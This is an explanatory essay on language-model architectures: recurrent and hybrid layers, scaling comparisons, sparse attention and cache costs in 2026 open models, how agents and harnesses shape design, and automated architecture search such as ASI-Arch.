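No update rule can make a fixed-size memory hold everything. With keys of two entries, only two keys can be at right angles to each other. Suppose the memory holds 5 under $(1,0)$ and 2 under $(0,1)$, and the layer now stores 7 under a third key, $(0.6,0.8)$. The memory predicts $0.6\times5+0.8\times2=4.6$, the residual is 2.4, and the correction turns the memory into $(6.44,\,3.92)$. The new key correctly returns 7, but the first key now returns 6.44 instead of 5, and the second returns 3.92 instead of 2. Longer keys raise the number of associations the memory can hold without interference, but that number is still limited. The 7-billion-parameter model in *Olmo Hybrid* (Merrill, Li and colleagues, 2026) combines such layers with attention layers. Each head has keys of 96 entries, so it can hold at most 96 associations before they start to disturb one another.

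One such recurrent layer uses about 1 MiB of memory however long the text is, while an attention layer with a typical compact cache uses 128 MiB for 32,000 tokens. The attention layer stores every key and value separately, so it can reproduce a telephone number from page 3 exactly. The recurrent layer has to select what to store before the question is available.

The recurrent layer is better at following a long series of changes. In a shell game, someone swaps five cups many times and the player must say where the ball is. A recurrent layer can update its memory at every swap. Under a widely held conjecture in the theory of computation, a transformer can't follow an unlimited number of swaps in a single pass, though it can write out the positions as it goes. To make swaps possible in the recurrent layer, Merrill and colleagues had to raise the limit on $\beta$ in the delta rule from 1 to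 2. With the lower limit, an update can erase what the memory holds along a given direction but can't reverse it. With $\beta=2$, an update along the direction $(1,-1)/\sqrt2$ turns a memory $(a,b)$ into $(b,a)$, while $\beta=1$ would leave the average of $a$ and $b$ in both places.

They also proved that some tasks need both kinds of layer. In one such task, a program shuffles several pointers to items in a long list, and the model must follow the shuffling and then recall exactly the item that one of the pointers points to. Small models trained on artificial tasks behaved as the theory predicts. The transformer failed at long shuffles. The recurrent model found the right bit 83 per cent of the time in a list of 64 and 68 per cent in a list of 128, where guessing would give 50. A model with both kinds of layer was nearly perfect on all the tasks.

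### Hybrid models against full attention

Several groups therefore build hybrid models, which mix recurrent layers with some attention layers. Two teams have trained a large hybrid and compared it with a similar transformer. Merrill and colleagues, mostly at the Allen Institute for AI, compared Olmo Hybrid with the institute's earlier Olmo 3. *Kimi Linear* (Zhang, Lin and colleagues, 2025) compares Moonshot AI's hybrid with a full-attention version of the same model. Both hybrids have three recurrent layers for every attention layer. The table gives the hybrid's score first and the transformer's second. Scores in different columns aren't comparable, because the model sizes, data and tests differ.

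| | Olmo Hybrid / Olmo 3 | Kimi Linear / full attention |
|---|---|---|
| Parameters | 7 billion | 48 billion, of which 3 billion are active per token |
| Training tokens | about 6 trillion | 1.4 trillion |
| Knowledge (MMLU-Pro) | 35.7 / 31.2 | 51.0 / 47.2 |
| Mathematics | 27.0 / 23.3 | 54.7 / 54.7 |
| Programming | 17.1 / 19.6 | 60.2 / 59.5 |
| Finding items in long texts (RULER) | 76.9 / 70.9 (64,000 tokens) | 84.3 / 81.3 (128,000 tokens) |

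Olmo Hybrid matched Olmo 3's loss on web text with 35 per cent fewer training tokens and its MMLU score with 49 per cent fewer. Because both models use about the same compute per token, these reductions correspond to compute-equivalent gains of about 1.5 and 2. After further training on selected data, the hybrid also outperformed Olmo 3 at programming.

The two models are closely but not perfectly matched. The hybrid has slightly more parameters, and its later training stage used larger batches and a different data mix. More importantly, three quarters of Olmo 3's layers already limited attention to the last 4,096 tokens to save compute, and Merrill and colleagues replaced these layers with recurrent ones. The experiment therefore shows that recurrent layers outperform attention limited to a short window, which is easier than outperforming full attention, particularly on long texts. The main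 reported gain of 14 points on RULER also reflects a change in how the model handles token order. When both models used the same method, the gain was 6 points.

Olmo Hybrid did less well after training for reasoning. With nearly the same recipe as Olmo 3, it kept its lead in knowledge but scored 55.2 against Olmo 3's 57.6 on the 2025 AIME, a mathematics competition, and 66.2 against 69.6 on the 2024 AIME. After two further stages, which train the model first to answer without long reasoning and then to prefer the better of two answers, the hybrid scored 10.1 on the 2024 AIME and Olmo 3 scored 23.5. Merrill and colleagues suspect that the recipe, which was made for a transformer, suits the hybrid poorly. They also had trouble with small rounding errors that build up as the recurrent memory passes from token to token. They may well be right about the recipe, but that would mean a developer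 who switches architecture has to redo a lot of later work.

Zhang and colleagues' comparison is stricter, because they trained both versions from scratch with the same recipe and the baseline had full attention in every layer. The detailed results in *Kimi Linear* are a little more mixed than its abstract, which says the hybrid was clearly better on every task evaluated. The hybrid tied on one mathematics test before fine-tuning and narrowly lost on two of the twelve tests after it (LiveBench and EvalPlus). It also lost on three of the eight long-text tests, though its average there was higher, at 54.5 against 52.2. On the 2025 AIME, it scored 21.3 after fine-tuning, against the transformer's 20.6, and its accuracy rose faster than the transformer's in reinforcement learning on mathematics problems. Hybrids therefore don't all share Olmo Hybrid's weakness in reasoning.

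The details of the recurrent layer also matter. Zhang and colleagues trained a third model that differed from their hybrid only in using Gated DeltaNet layers instead of their own. It averaged 51.2 on long texts, below the transformer, so their hybrid's advantage there came from its finer control over forgetting and not from hybridisation as such.

### How many attention layers a hybrid needs

Experiments on the proportion of attention layers mostly agree. *A Systematic Analysis of Hybrid Linear Attention* (2025) found that this proportion made almost no difference to general language modelling but a large difference to recall. Models without attention layers scored between 0.1 and 0.35 on a recall test, compared with about 0.42 for full attention, and most designs reached or came near that level with one attention layer in four. Zhang and colleagues also found one in four best in a smaller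 version of their model. At that proportion, perplexity (a measure of prediction error, where lower is better) was 5.65, compared with 5.77 for attention in every layer and 5.82 for one layer in sixteen.

Exact recall matters for only some tokens in ordinary text, so losing it barely changes average loss. A researcher who looked only at average loss could therefore conclude that attention is dispensable, even though a user who asks for a detail from a long document would notice the poorer recall at once.

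Merrill and colleagues tested hybrids with several proportions and arrangements of attention layers at seven model sizes. At 1 billion parameters, error in bits per byte (lower is better) was 0.682 for the transformer, 0.674 for a hybrid with attention in half its layers, 0.669 with a quarter, and 0.675 with an eighth. Concentrating the attention layers in the middle of the network gave 0.672. The hybrids' scores differ less from one another than the best one differs from the transformer's. This supports counting many arrangements of the same parts as one design, which is part of the limited-space argument, at least for this family and up to this size.

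The same experiments suggest that an advantage at small sizes may not hold at larger ones. A hybrid with a different type of layer, Mamba-2, beat the transformer at all six sizes up to 760 million parameters but lost at 1 billion, by 0.698 to 0.682. Each size was run only once, so the reversal could be partly chance.

### A better exponent or a constant factor

The transformer's advantage over the LSTM grew with scale. So far, the hybrids' advantage over the transformer looks more like a constant factor.

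Merrill and colleagues fitted the Chinchilla formula to 35 measurements for each architecture, from models with 60 million to 1 billion parameters. The exponents of the hybrid and the transformer were statistically indistinguishable. When the researchers fixed all exponents at 0.22, only the coefficient of the data term differed clearly, at 83.7 for the hybrid and 94.9 for the transformer. The hybrid then needs fewer tokens by a factor of $(94.9/83.7)^{1/0.22}\approx1.8$ to reach any given value of the data term. They also project that the reduction in tokens grows from a factor of 1.3 at 1 billion parameters to 1.9 at 70 billion. This growth is much less certain, because it appears to come from the fits with free exponents, which they consider too imprecise for comparing individual coefficients. They project that the hybrid's loss is 0.042 lower at $10^{22}$ operations, but the interval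 for this difference includes zero.

Zhang and colleagues fitted curves to five model sizes, from 653 million to 1.7 billion active parameters, and found that the transformer needed 1.16 times as much compute as their hybrid to reach the same loss. They had tuned the training settings for the transformer and reused them for the hybrid, so the true figure may be somewhat higher. The next table compares the fitted exponents for compute. For Merrill and colleagues' models, these are calculated from the separate exponents for size and data. The numbers are comparable only within a row, because the teams used different data and formulas.

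| Comparison | Parameters | Exponent of the first | Exponent of the second |
|---|---|---|---|
| LSTM and modern transformer | 1.6–29 million | 0.067 | 0.093 |
| 2017-style and modern transformer | 1.6–29 million | 0.089 | 0.093 |
| Transformer and Olmo-style hybrid | 60 million–1 billion | 0.115 | 0.111 |
| Full attention and Kimi Linear | 0.65–1.7 billion active | 0.0536 | 0.0527 |

Neither hybrid study found a higher exponent for the hybrid. Zhang and colleagues' two fitted curves cross at about $3\times10^{24}$ operations, beyond which full attention would be ahead. That prediction deserves little trust because it depends on a difference of 0.0009 between fits to five models each, but the data give no sign that the hybrid's lead grows with scale.

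Merrill and colleagues have a theory of why the exponent should stay the same. Like Millidge, they attribute the slope of the curve to the text, which contains a few common tasks and many rare ones. They add that a more expressive architecture can learn some of the tasks with fewer examples, which lowers the whole curve without changing its slope. However, one of their results fits the theory poorly. Recurrent layers without the change that makes swaps possible should be less expressive, yet they scaled about as well as layers with it. The researchers accept that the advantage may have another source, such as more stable training.

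The theory also doesn't explain the LSTM's low exponent, since the LSTM and the transformer were trained on the same text. Recurrence by itself doesn't seem to be the cause, because a purely recurrent model made of Gated DeltaNet layers did slightly better than the transformer at all seven model sizes that Merrill and colleagues tested. The LSTM may have fallen behind because of its particular flaws, in which case modern designs without those flaws would all have nearly parallel scaling curves. It may also have fallen behind because Gundlach and colleagues increased only its width.

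A constant factor of this size is useful to developers but modest. Gundlach and colleagues cite an estimate that the compute used for notable models grows 4.1-fold a year. At that pace, a gain of 1.16 equals five or six weeks of growth, and a gain of 1.8 equals about five months. The hybrids' memory savings on long texts may matter more than either gain, but loss curves don't measure them.

The experiments can rule out a large difference in exponents more easily than a small one. The exponents of the 2017-style and modern transformers, 0.089 and 0.093, are so close that Gundlach and colleagues treat the newer design's advantage as constant. But if the difference is real, the advantage nearly doubles between $10^{16}$ operations and the compute budgets of 2023. A successor with an exponent 4 or 5 per cent better than the transformer's could therefore look like another constant-factor improvement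 in tests like these, and only a much more expensive series of training runs would reveal the difference.

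## Deployed models and the demands of agents

In controlled experiments, hybrid models predict text only slightly better than transformers, but developers of large open models have adopted them, along with other changes to the attention used in the original 2017 transformer, and cite agents as one reason. Released models show which designs companies trust with their largest training runs, but not how much a design contributes, because a release usually changes data, training and architecture at once. This evidence also excludes much of the frontier, because OpenAI, Anthropic and Google don't disclose the designs of their leading closed models.

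### What open models keep and what they change

*DeepSeek-V4* (2026) reports that DeepSeek's models retain the transformer architecture, and the other leading open models also retain it in outline. Their layers still add their results to a residual stream, and most layers still pair a part that moves information between tokens with a feed-forward part. Nearly all the large models now use a mixture of experts for the feed-forward part. Moonshot AI's Kimi K3, for instance, has 2.8 trillion parameters and uses 104 billion of them for each token.

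The models differ most in how their layers access earlier text. The table, based on specifications in Raschka's *LLM Architecture Gallery*, sorts layers into three kinds. In a full attention layer, each token can attend to every earlier token separately. A sparse or compressed attention layer also keeps a record that grows with the text, but reads only a selection or a condensed version of it. A recurrent layer has a fixed-size memory.

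| Model | Release in 2026 | Full attention layers | Sparse or compressed attention layers | Recurrent layers | KV cache per token |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K2.5 | January | 61 | 0 | 0 | 69 KiB |
| Kimi K3 | July | 24 | 0 | 69 | 27 KiB |
| K3's successor | November | 0 | 24 | 69 | 33 KiB |
| Qwen3.5, 397 billion parameters | February | 15 | 0 | 45 | 30 KiB |
| Qwen3.8, 27 billion parameters | August | 16 | 0 | 48 | 64 KiB |
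| GLM-5 | February | 0 | 78 | 0 | 107 KiB |
| GLM, 320 billion parameters | August | 0 | 11 | 34 | 12 KiB |
| GLM-5.4 | November | 0 | 78 | 0 | 93 KiB |
| MiniMax M2.5 | February | 62 | 0 | 0 | 248 KiB |
| MiniMax M3 | June | 3 | 57 | 0 | 120 KiB |
| M3's successor | October | 0 | 60 | 0 | 120 KiB |
| DeepSeek V4-Pro | April | 0 | 61 | 0 | 10 KiB |
| DeepSeek V4.1-Flash | September | 0 | 38 | 0 | 3 KiB |

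(The cache figures assume two bytes per number. DeepSeek V4.1-Flash has two more layers, which read only the most recent tokens.)

Every model family in the table still uses attention, though several no longer use full attention. The gallery lists 23 models released in October and November 2026, and 16 of them use full attention in at least some layers. Most of those 16 are small. Only five of the twelve models with more than 250 billion parameters use it, and they do so in about a quarter of their layers or fewer, which is close to the proportion that worked best in the controlled experiments on hybrids.

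Useful parts spread quickly between rivals. DeepSeek introduced its sparse attention in 2025, and within about a year it was in models from Tencent, Mistral and Moonshot AI, as well as in GLM-5, from the Chinese company Z.ai. Kimi Delta Attention, the recurrent layer from *Kimi Linear*, spread similarly, as did DeepSeek's version of hyperconnections, which carry several residual streams side by side. DeepSeek's engineers found that training often became unstable when they stacked many layers with freely learned mixing between the streams, so they restricted the mixing matrix to non-negative entries whose rows and columns each sum to one. Such a matrix can move signal between streams, turning (10, 0) into (8, 2) for example, but it can't amplify the total, however many layers apply it. According to Raschka's *Recent Developments in LLM Architectures*, DeepSeek published the technique on the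 last day of 2025 after testing it on a 27-billion-parameter model, and used it in a 1.6-trillion-parameter model four months later.

This speed supports the limited-space claim for combinations of known parts. Once a promising part is public, several well-funded groups will test it at scale within months, so a decade is ample time to work through those combinations. But how quickly groups test known parts doesn't indicate how long the field will need to find a part that nobody has published.

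More recently, some models have gained depth by running the same layers more than once. GLM-5.4 has 78 distinct layers but runs the middle 28 twice, so each token passes through 106 layers. NVIDIA and Thinking Machines Lab released smaller looped models in the same two months. Looping gives a model more successive steps per token without more weights, which eases the limit on how much a transformer can compute in a single pass. It doesn't automatically save memory. A looped model with 4 billion parameters, built for agents and released in July, runs 22 layers twice and needs a cache for all 44 passes, at 4 KiB each. GLM-5.4 avoids most of the extra cache memory because a layer's second pass reuses the keys and values that its first pass selected.

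### Why agents strain a transformer

A question to a chatbot and its answer might each take a few hundred tokens. An agent that repairs a program reads files, runs commands, reads the error messages and tries again, and all of this goes into the record that the model processes before its next step. This adds computation both in prefill, when the model processes each new input, and in decoding, when it uses the stored record to generate each token.

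IBM's Granite 4.1 30B, which has full attention in all 64 of its layers, shows how large the record gets. Each layer stores a key and a value for 8 heads, with 128 numbers in each and two bytes per number:

$$2\times 8\times 128\times 2\ \text{bytes}=4\ \text{KiB per token and layer.}$$

At 4 KiB per layer, a model with attention in all 64 layers needs 256 KiB of cache per token. The 27-billion-parameter Qwen3.8 also has 64 layers and needs 4 KiB per attention layer, but only 16 of its layers use attention, so it needs 64 KiB per token. Over 1,048,576 tokens, each KiB per token adds up to one GiB, so the two caches fill 256 GiB and 64 GiB. The last column of the table therefore also gives the cache size in GiB for about a million tokens. Qwen3.8's weights take up about 50 GiB, so its cache for one long task can be larger than the model itself, even though only a quarter of its layers use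 attention.

Reading the cache again for every new token also takes time. A chip that reads 8 terabytes a second takes about 9 milliseconds to read 64 GiB and 34 milliseconds to read 256 GiB. A chip serving many users at once can read the weights once for all of them, but it has to read each user's cache separately.

Losing the cache requires even more computation. Suppose an agent takes 500 steps and each adds 2,000 tokens to the record. If the system keeps the cache throughout, the model processes one million input tokens. If the system has to discard the cache after every step, perhaps because other users need the memory while the agent waits for a tool, the model processes 2,000 tokens at the first step, 4,000 at the second, and so on up to a million, for a total of about 250 million. Companies therefore move idle caches to cheaper storage and load them back later, so larger caches also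 need more disk space and network bandwidth.

### Sparse attention and the cost that remains

Eight of the thirteen models in the table limit what attention reads. DeepSeek V4 alternates between two ways of doing so. In V4-Flash, its smaller version, 20 layers condense every 128 tokens into a single entry and read all the entries, according to *Language Models Can Control Their Own Attention* (2026). A text of 1,048,576 tokens becomes 8,192 entries. Another 21 layers compress the text less and then choose which entries to read. They do this with a small additional network called an indexer, in four steps:

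1. The layer condenses each short run of tokens into one entry, a weighted average with learned weights.
2. The indexer computes a short key for each entry, and several short queries for the current token.
3. It scores every entry $s$ for the current token $t$:

$$I_{t,s}=\sum_h w_{t,h}\,\max(0,\;q_{t,h}\cdot k_s).$$

4. The layer keeps the highest-scoring entries, 512 of them in V4-Flash, and applies ordinary softmax attention to these and to an uncompressed window of the most recent tokens.

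Here $q_{t,h}$ is the query of indexer head $h$, $k_s$ is the key of the entry, and $w_{t,h}$ is that head's weight for the current token. Suppose two heads have weights 0.7 and 0.3. An entry whose products with the two queries are 2 and −1 scores 1.4, because the negative product counts as zero. An entry with products 1 and 3 scores 1.6, so it ranks higher.

If each entry covered four tokens, a million-token text would have about 262,000 entries, and attention would read 0.2 per cent of them. But the indexer would still score all 262,000 for every new token. Its computation per token therefore grows in proportion to the text's length, and its total computation grows with the square of that length, as in full attention. The indexer needs much less computation for each comparison because it uses shorter vectors and four-bit numbers. At a million tokens, V4-Pro needs 27 per cent as much arithmetic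 per token as DeepSeek's previous model, V3.2, and 10 per cent as much cache.

*DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* (2026) describes DeepSeek's next design, which reduces the repeated scanning. In the upper half of the network, the first indexer scans the whole text and also picks out a pool of candidates, for example 2,048 blocks of 8 positions each. Later indexers in that half search only these 16,384 positions, however long the text is. The first scan and the scans in the lower half remain, but lengthening the text 256-fold, from about 4,000 tokens to a million, raises the arithmetic per generated token by only a quarter.

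Selecting entries doesn't by itself shrink the cache, because the model has to keep every entry in case it is selected for a later token. When Moonshot AI converted the 24 full attention layers of Kimi K3 to sparse attention, the cache grew from 27 to 33 KiB per token. The extra 6 KiB matches the size of one 128-number indexer key in each of those layers. MiniMax's last three full attention layers became sparse in October, and its cache stayed at 120 KiB. To shrink the cache, developers must compress the entries, share them between layers, or replace attention layers with recurrent ones.

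If an indexer misses an important entry, the entry stays in the cache and a later token with a different query can still retrieve it, whereas a recurrent layer can't recover an item it has overwritten. Still, DeepSeek's engineers warn that selection errors might degrade the model in cases they haven't tested. On a test of retrieval from long conversations, V4-Pro's performance was stable up to about 128,000 tokens and then declined. At a million tokens it scored 83.5, ahead of Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro at 76.3 and behind Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 at 92.9. Both competitors' designs are secret, so the scores don't show whether sparse attention caused V4-Pro to trail Claude.

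### The reasons developers give

DeepSeek's reports explicitly link architecture to agents. *DeepSeek-V4* gives two reasons in its introduction for making long contexts more efficient. Models that reason at length before answering are constrained by the quadratic growth of attention's computation, and long tasks, including complex work by agents, have emerged. By September 2026, DeepSeek was putting agents first. The abstract of *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* opens with the spread of long-running agents, and the design is based on the observation that such agents read far more than they write.

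That observation led DeepSeek to split the network's 40 layers into two halves. The upper half derives all its long-range keys and values from the lower half's final output, instead of computing them layer by layer as an ordinary transformer would, so most input tokens pass only through the lower half. The model therefore uses 8 billion parameters per token when reading and 16 billion when writing. This would save little for a chatbot that writes long answers to short questions. Together with sharing between layers and four-bit storage, the design reduces the long-range cache to 890 bytes per token. A million tokens then take less than 1 GiB, compared with 256 GiB in the example with full attention everywhere.

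Raschka sees the same motive across the open models of spring 2026. In Google's small Gemma 4 models, later layers reuse the keys and values of earlier ones, which saves 2.7 GB at 128,000 tokens in the smallest model. The coding company Poolside gives fewer query heads to the layers that attend to the whole text. He observes that reasoning models and agents keep more tokens around for longer, so cache size and memory traffic soon become the main constraints. The influence of agents can't be cleanly separated from that of reasoning models, which would have pushed developers to make long contexts more efficient even without agents.

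There is good evidence that agents affect the architecture of new models, but most of these architectural changes are meant to reduce costs. DeepSeek says its bottleneck is the cost of deployment, and a design that makes a long record cheaper to keep doesn't necessarily help the model plan or learn from its mistakes. When developers wanted agents that were better at their tasks, they mostly changed the training. GLM-5.1 kept GLM-5's architecture and was designed for longer coding tasks. MiniMax took the same approach with M2.7, as did Moonshot AI with a coding model in June. DeepSeek did change the architecture of V4.1-Flash, but its engineers say the substantive changes in post-training came from better data and more practice tasks, and they report no new post-training algorithm.

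Some agent developers have felt no need for a new architecture. One 33-billion-parameter model released in October for coding and tool use has full attention in all 52 layers and accepts up to 524,288 tokens. At that length, its cache takes up 104 GiB. Its developers evidently found that memory use acceptable, or expected few users to need the full length.

### MiniMax's return to full attention

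The Chinese company MiniMax moved away from full attention, then back to it, then away again. Its M1 model used Lightning Attention, a form of linear attention. M1's successor, M2, released in October 2025, used full attention in every layer. MiniMax (2025) explained that the cheaper kinds of attention weren't yet clearly better than the full kind in large-scale commercial use.

Linear attention had seemed adequate on ordinary prompts, but its accuracy was poor in reasoning and in tasks with many turns, which are the kind of work that agents do. VentureBeat's *MiniMax teases upcoming M3 model with new sparse attention mechanism* describes the weakness as a failure of multi-hop reasoning, the ability to connect clues from different parts of a long document, and adds that the deficits appeared at larger scale. A screening experiment on short prompts would have approved the design, which is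 the risk with small tests of architectures that earlier sections raised in theory.

MiniMax also tried a hybrid of full attention and sliding-window attention, in which a layer uses only the most recent tokens. LMSYS (2025), an organisation that develops software for running language models, reports that the team mixed the two kinds within each layer to try to balance the load between processors, and that the experiment failed. LMSYS also lists practical problems that any replacement for full attention has to solve. One is prefix caching. In a long dialogue, most of each request repeats earlier text, and a system can reuse the stored keys and values for any opening stretch that two requests share. The system can't recover a recurrent layer's memory at 8,000 tokens from its memory at 10,000, so it has to save snapshots and may not have one from the right point. The other problem is speculative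 decoding, in which a small model drafts several tokens and the large model checks them together. When the large model rejects a draft, a transformer deletes the last few cache entries, but a recurrent layer has to restore an earlier state.

Agents depend on both techniques more than chatbots do, because they return to the same record hundreds of times and people wait for long chains of steps to finish. Their demands can therefore favour the established design, though with it M2 had to accept a shorter context. Raschka's *MiniMax M2 Technical Report Notes* gives the limit as 196,608 tokens, at which the model's cache would already fill about 46 GiB.

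Many people took M2 as proof that efficient attention had failed. *Trouble in LA LA Land* (tscholak, 2025), by a researcher who works on hybrid models, objected that MiniMax hadn't said that, and the company's later models support the objection. M3, from June 2026, uses sparse attention in 57 of its 60 layers and accepts about a million tokens. According to MiniMax's own figures, reported in *MiniMax Goes Sparse* (2026), it reads input 9.7 times faster and generates text 15.6 times faster at that length. Its October successor uses sparse attention in all 60 layers.

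MiniMax didn't return to linear attention, however. Sparse attention keeps a separate record of the earlier text, as full attention does, so it may avoid the weakness that M1's successor was meant to fix. Moonshot AI and Alibaba, the developer of Qwen, instead built hybrids with newer recurrent layers. The Ling models used Lightning Attention at a trillion parameters in the first half of 2026 and switched to Kimi Delta Attention from August, which hints that the type of recurrent layer was part of the problem. Nobody has published a comparison at that scale that would settle the matter. At the least, MiniMax's failure applied to particular designs under particular conditions, and eight months later the company had found a design it preferred to full attention.

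### Memory that lasts

None of these changes gives a model a lasting memory of its own work, because its weights stay frozen no matter how long its context is. *DeepSeek-V4* mentions online learning, a form of continual learning, only as a future possibility that would build on efficient long contexts.

Some new components are called memories, but they serve a different purpose. V4.1-Flash contains one called Engram. It takes the last two, three and four tokens, converts each of these short sequences into addresses with a fixed rule, and fetches the vectors stored there. The network then decides from the context how much of the fetched material to use. This relieves the layers of recomputing common facts, such as what usually follows the first half of a famous name. The model has two such modules, each with eight tables for each of the three sequence lengths. Every table holds about 16 million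 vectors of 256 numbers, so the total is

$$2\times3\times8\times16{,}000{,}000\times256\approx 197\ \text{billion}$$

parameters, of which any one token uses very few. Since the addresses depend only on the text, the system can fetch the vectors from ordinary memory ahead of time. Alibaba and the Chinese company Meituan also use large lookup tables of this kind.

DeepSeek's engineers report that the base version of V4.1-Flash is comparable to that of V4-Pro in knowledge, reasoning and coding with a third of the parameters, or nearly half if Engram is counted. This is encouraging but hard to attribute to any one change, because they also credit better training data. More importantly for agents, Engram's tables are filled during training and don't change in use, so an agent that learns on Monday how a company's software is organised can't store this in Engram for Tuesday.

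Recurrent layers do learn while a model is in use, in a limited sense. The delta rule, which controls the memory $S$ in Kimi Delta Attention and its relatives, can be written without fading as

$$S_t=S_{t-1}-\beta_t\,\nabla_S\,\tfrac12\big\lVert S\,k_t-v_t\big\rVert^2,$$

with the gradient taken at $S_{t-1}$. This is one step of gradient descent, the method by which developers train whole networks, on the task of predicting the value $v_t$ from the key $k_t$. Each recurrent layer thus contains a small model that trains on the text as it arrives. Kimi K3 has 69 such layers. A developer could in principle save their memories at the end of one task and load them at the start of the next. But they have a fixed size, and new associations eventually disturb old ones. *Linear Attention Architectures* points out a further restriction. Kimi Delta Attention can forget different parts of its memory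 at different rates, but a single number, $\beta_t$, still sets the strength of each correction. The layer can't write firmly to one part of a key and cautiously to another.

In practice, developers make learning last by training the model again. Z.ai released GLM-5.1 eight weeks after GLM-5, and MiniMax released M2.7 five weeks after M2.5, both without changing the main architecture. Developers can also add a small set of weights to a finished model. In July 2026 one group adapted the 27-billion-parameter Qwen3.6 to coding and long tasks with an add-on of 934 megabytes, less than 2 per cent of the model's size. Such updates pass on lessons useful to many customers, but they don't teach an agent what is specific to one customer's projects unless someone collects the data and runs the training for that customer.

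The need to learn on the job is the strongest remaining argument that agents require a new architecture, because retraining meets that need slowly and from outside the agent. The released models don't show whether a better solution would take a new architecture or only a new training method, since none of the designs described here attempts the whole task of learning on the job.

### The harness as a substitute

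Developers can also leave the model unchanged and improve the harness around it. A harness can summarise old steps when the record gets too long, drop material that no longer matters, or keep notes in files that the agent reads later. If such measures are enough, agents give developers little reason to change the architecture.

*DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* directly measures how much the harness matters. DeepSeek's engineers tested one copy of the model with eight harness configurations, keeping the model settings and the tasks the same. They included software engineering tasks from DeepSWE and command-line tasks from Terminal-Bench.

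| Model and test | Harnesses | Lowest score | Highest score | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| V4.1-Flash on DeepSWE | 8 | 65.5 | 74.2 | 8.7 |
| V4.1-Flash on Terminal-Bench 2.1 | 8 | 84.1 | 90.6 | 6.5 |

DeepSeek reasonably concludes that the model's abilities carry over well from one harness to another, but the differences between harnesses are large compared with those between models. The previous V4-Flash scored 54.4 on DeepSWE and 82.7 on Terminal-Bench, and V4.1-Flash's best results are 19.8 and 7.9 points higher. On DeepSWE, the choice of harness changes the score nearly half as much as the new generation of model did, and on Terminal-Bench about four fifths as much. V4.1-Flash's reported lead over Anthropic's Opus 5 on Terminal-Bench, 90.6 to 89.1, would have disappeared if DeepSeek had used Anthropic's Claude Code harness, with which the model scored 88.0. More elaborate harnesses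 aren't always better, since V4.1-Flash's two highest scores on each test came from simple ones, mini-SWE and the minimal mode of DeepSeek's own harness.

A harness can also divide the record among several agents. In DeepSeek's preliminary experiments, a lead agent created teammates that started with either an empty context or a copy of the lead's history. The agents worked on the same files and exchanged messages. On ProgramBench, a test of building whole programs, 30 per cent of the teams' attempts came close to a complete solution within eight hours, compared with 20 per cent for a single agent. On another set of long software tasks, teams scored 32.9 after 20 hours and single agents scored 28.2. Teams and single agents had equal time, but a team working in parallel can use more compute in that time. DeepSeek had also trained the model to delegate and communicate, so the gain isn't due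 to the harness alone.

These results suggest that some of an agent's failures come from its harness rather than its architecture. With the least suitable harness, V4.1-Flash failed in 34.5 per cent of its attempts on DeepSWE and 15.9 per cent on Terminal-Bench. Switching to the best harness removed about a quarter of the DeepSWE failures and two fifths of those on Terminal-Bench. Most of the failures remained, and the scores don't show whether training, architecture or something else caused them.

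But a harness can only rearrange what the model is able to use. Notes help if the model recognises what is worth writing down and later finds the right note, and a summary may leave out a detail that later matters. Benchmark tasks also last hours at most. A new employee gets better at the work over months through practice that would be hard to put into notes, and the coding tests don't measure that kind of improvement. The tests are some evidence that new architectures aren't urgently needed for tasks of the length developers now test, but they provide very little evidence about work that continues for months.

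Harness and architecture aren't strict alternatives. A harness that feeds a model long files, tool results and notes makes it more valuable to process input with little compute, as DeepSeek designed V4.1-Flash to do. The company's engineers now plan to develop model and harness together. If others do the same, the harness will become another advantage of transformers, because developers will already have adjusted their training and surrounding software to each other. Olmo Hybrid's losses in reasoning under a recipe made for a transformer suggest how much this could disadvantage a new architecture.

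## Automated searches for new architectures

A program can try far more designs than a group of people can, so automated search is the most direct test of the claim that the space of architectures is limited. Researchers have run such searches for about ten years, and since 2023 some have used language models to write the candidate designs.

### Choosing from a list

Neural architecture search took its modern form in 2016, when Barret Zoph and Quoc Le at Google trained one network to propose designs for others. A program built and trained each proposed network, then used its accuracy to reward the network that proposed it. This took an enormous amount of computation, and later methods needed less. Some kept a population of designs, altered the best and discarded the worst. Others trained a single large network that contained every option and scored each candidate as a part of it. Jeong, Kim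 and Kim (2026) point out in *Agentic Neural Architecture Search* that nearly all these methods chose from options that people had fixed beforehand, and that most of the research tested convolutional networks for classifying images. One group instead assembled models from basic mathematical operations, but this took a prohibitive amount of computation.

Automated search has contributed little to today's language models. People devised attention, residual connections, mixture of experts and the delta rule. One exception is Swish, an activation function that a Google search program found in 2017. It is now part of SwiGLU, which many models use in their feed-forward blocks. But other researchers had already proposed the same function under another name, and SwiGLU as a whole brought only a small gain in Gundlach and colleagues' ablation experiments.

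### ASI-Arch

Xu, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Neural Architecture Discovery via Autonomous Evolution*, replaced the list with language models that write code. Their system, ASI-Arch, starts from DeltaNet, a linear attention layer that uses the delta rule without fading, and repeats four steps:

1. A language model reads summaries of earlier designs and notes from about 100 research papers, then writes the code for a new layer and explains the idea.
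2. Other models reject near-copies of earlier ideas and code with obvious faults, such as letting the network see later tokens.
3. The system trains a small network with the new layer, repairs the code if it crashes, and tests the result.
4. Another model compares the design with its relatives and stores the conclusions for later rounds.

The system ranks designs by

$$\text{fitness}=\tfrac13\big[\sigma(\Delta_{\text{loss}})+\sigma(\Delta_{\text{tests}})+J\big],$$

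where the two $\Delta$ terms are the improvements over DeltaNet in loss and test scores, $\sigma$ is an S-shaped function that flattens large improvements, and $J$ is a language model's opinion of the design's novelty, elegance and efficiency, on a scale from 0 to 1. A third of the fitness is therefore a matter of taste, and taste counts for more once the measured gains reach the flat part of the curve.

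| Stage | Parameters | Training tokens | Designs tested | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exploration | 20 million | 1 billion | 1,773 | 1,350 passed the filter |
| Verification | 340 million | 1 billion | about 150 | 105 called state of the art |
| Final test | 1.3 billion | 15 billion | 5 | 4 finished above Mamba2 |

"State of the art" here refers to the team's own tests at 340 million parameters, whose listed baselines are DeltaNet and Gated DeltaNet. The next table compares the five finalists at 1.3 billion parameters with Mamba2, a recurrent layer designed by people.

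| Model | Average on 14 tests | Difference from DeltaNet | Perplexity on Wikipedia text |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeltaNet | 51.04 | | 17.00 |
| Gated DeltaNet | 50.46 | −0.58 | 16.84 |
| Mamba2 | 51.38 | +0.34 | 16.66 |
| FusionGatedFIRNet | 52.01 | +0.97 | 15.77 |
| HierGateNet | 51.79 | +0.75 | 16.65 |
| ContentSharpRouter | 51.61 | +0.57 | 16.05 |
| PathGateFusionNet | 51.48 | +0.44 | 16.18 |
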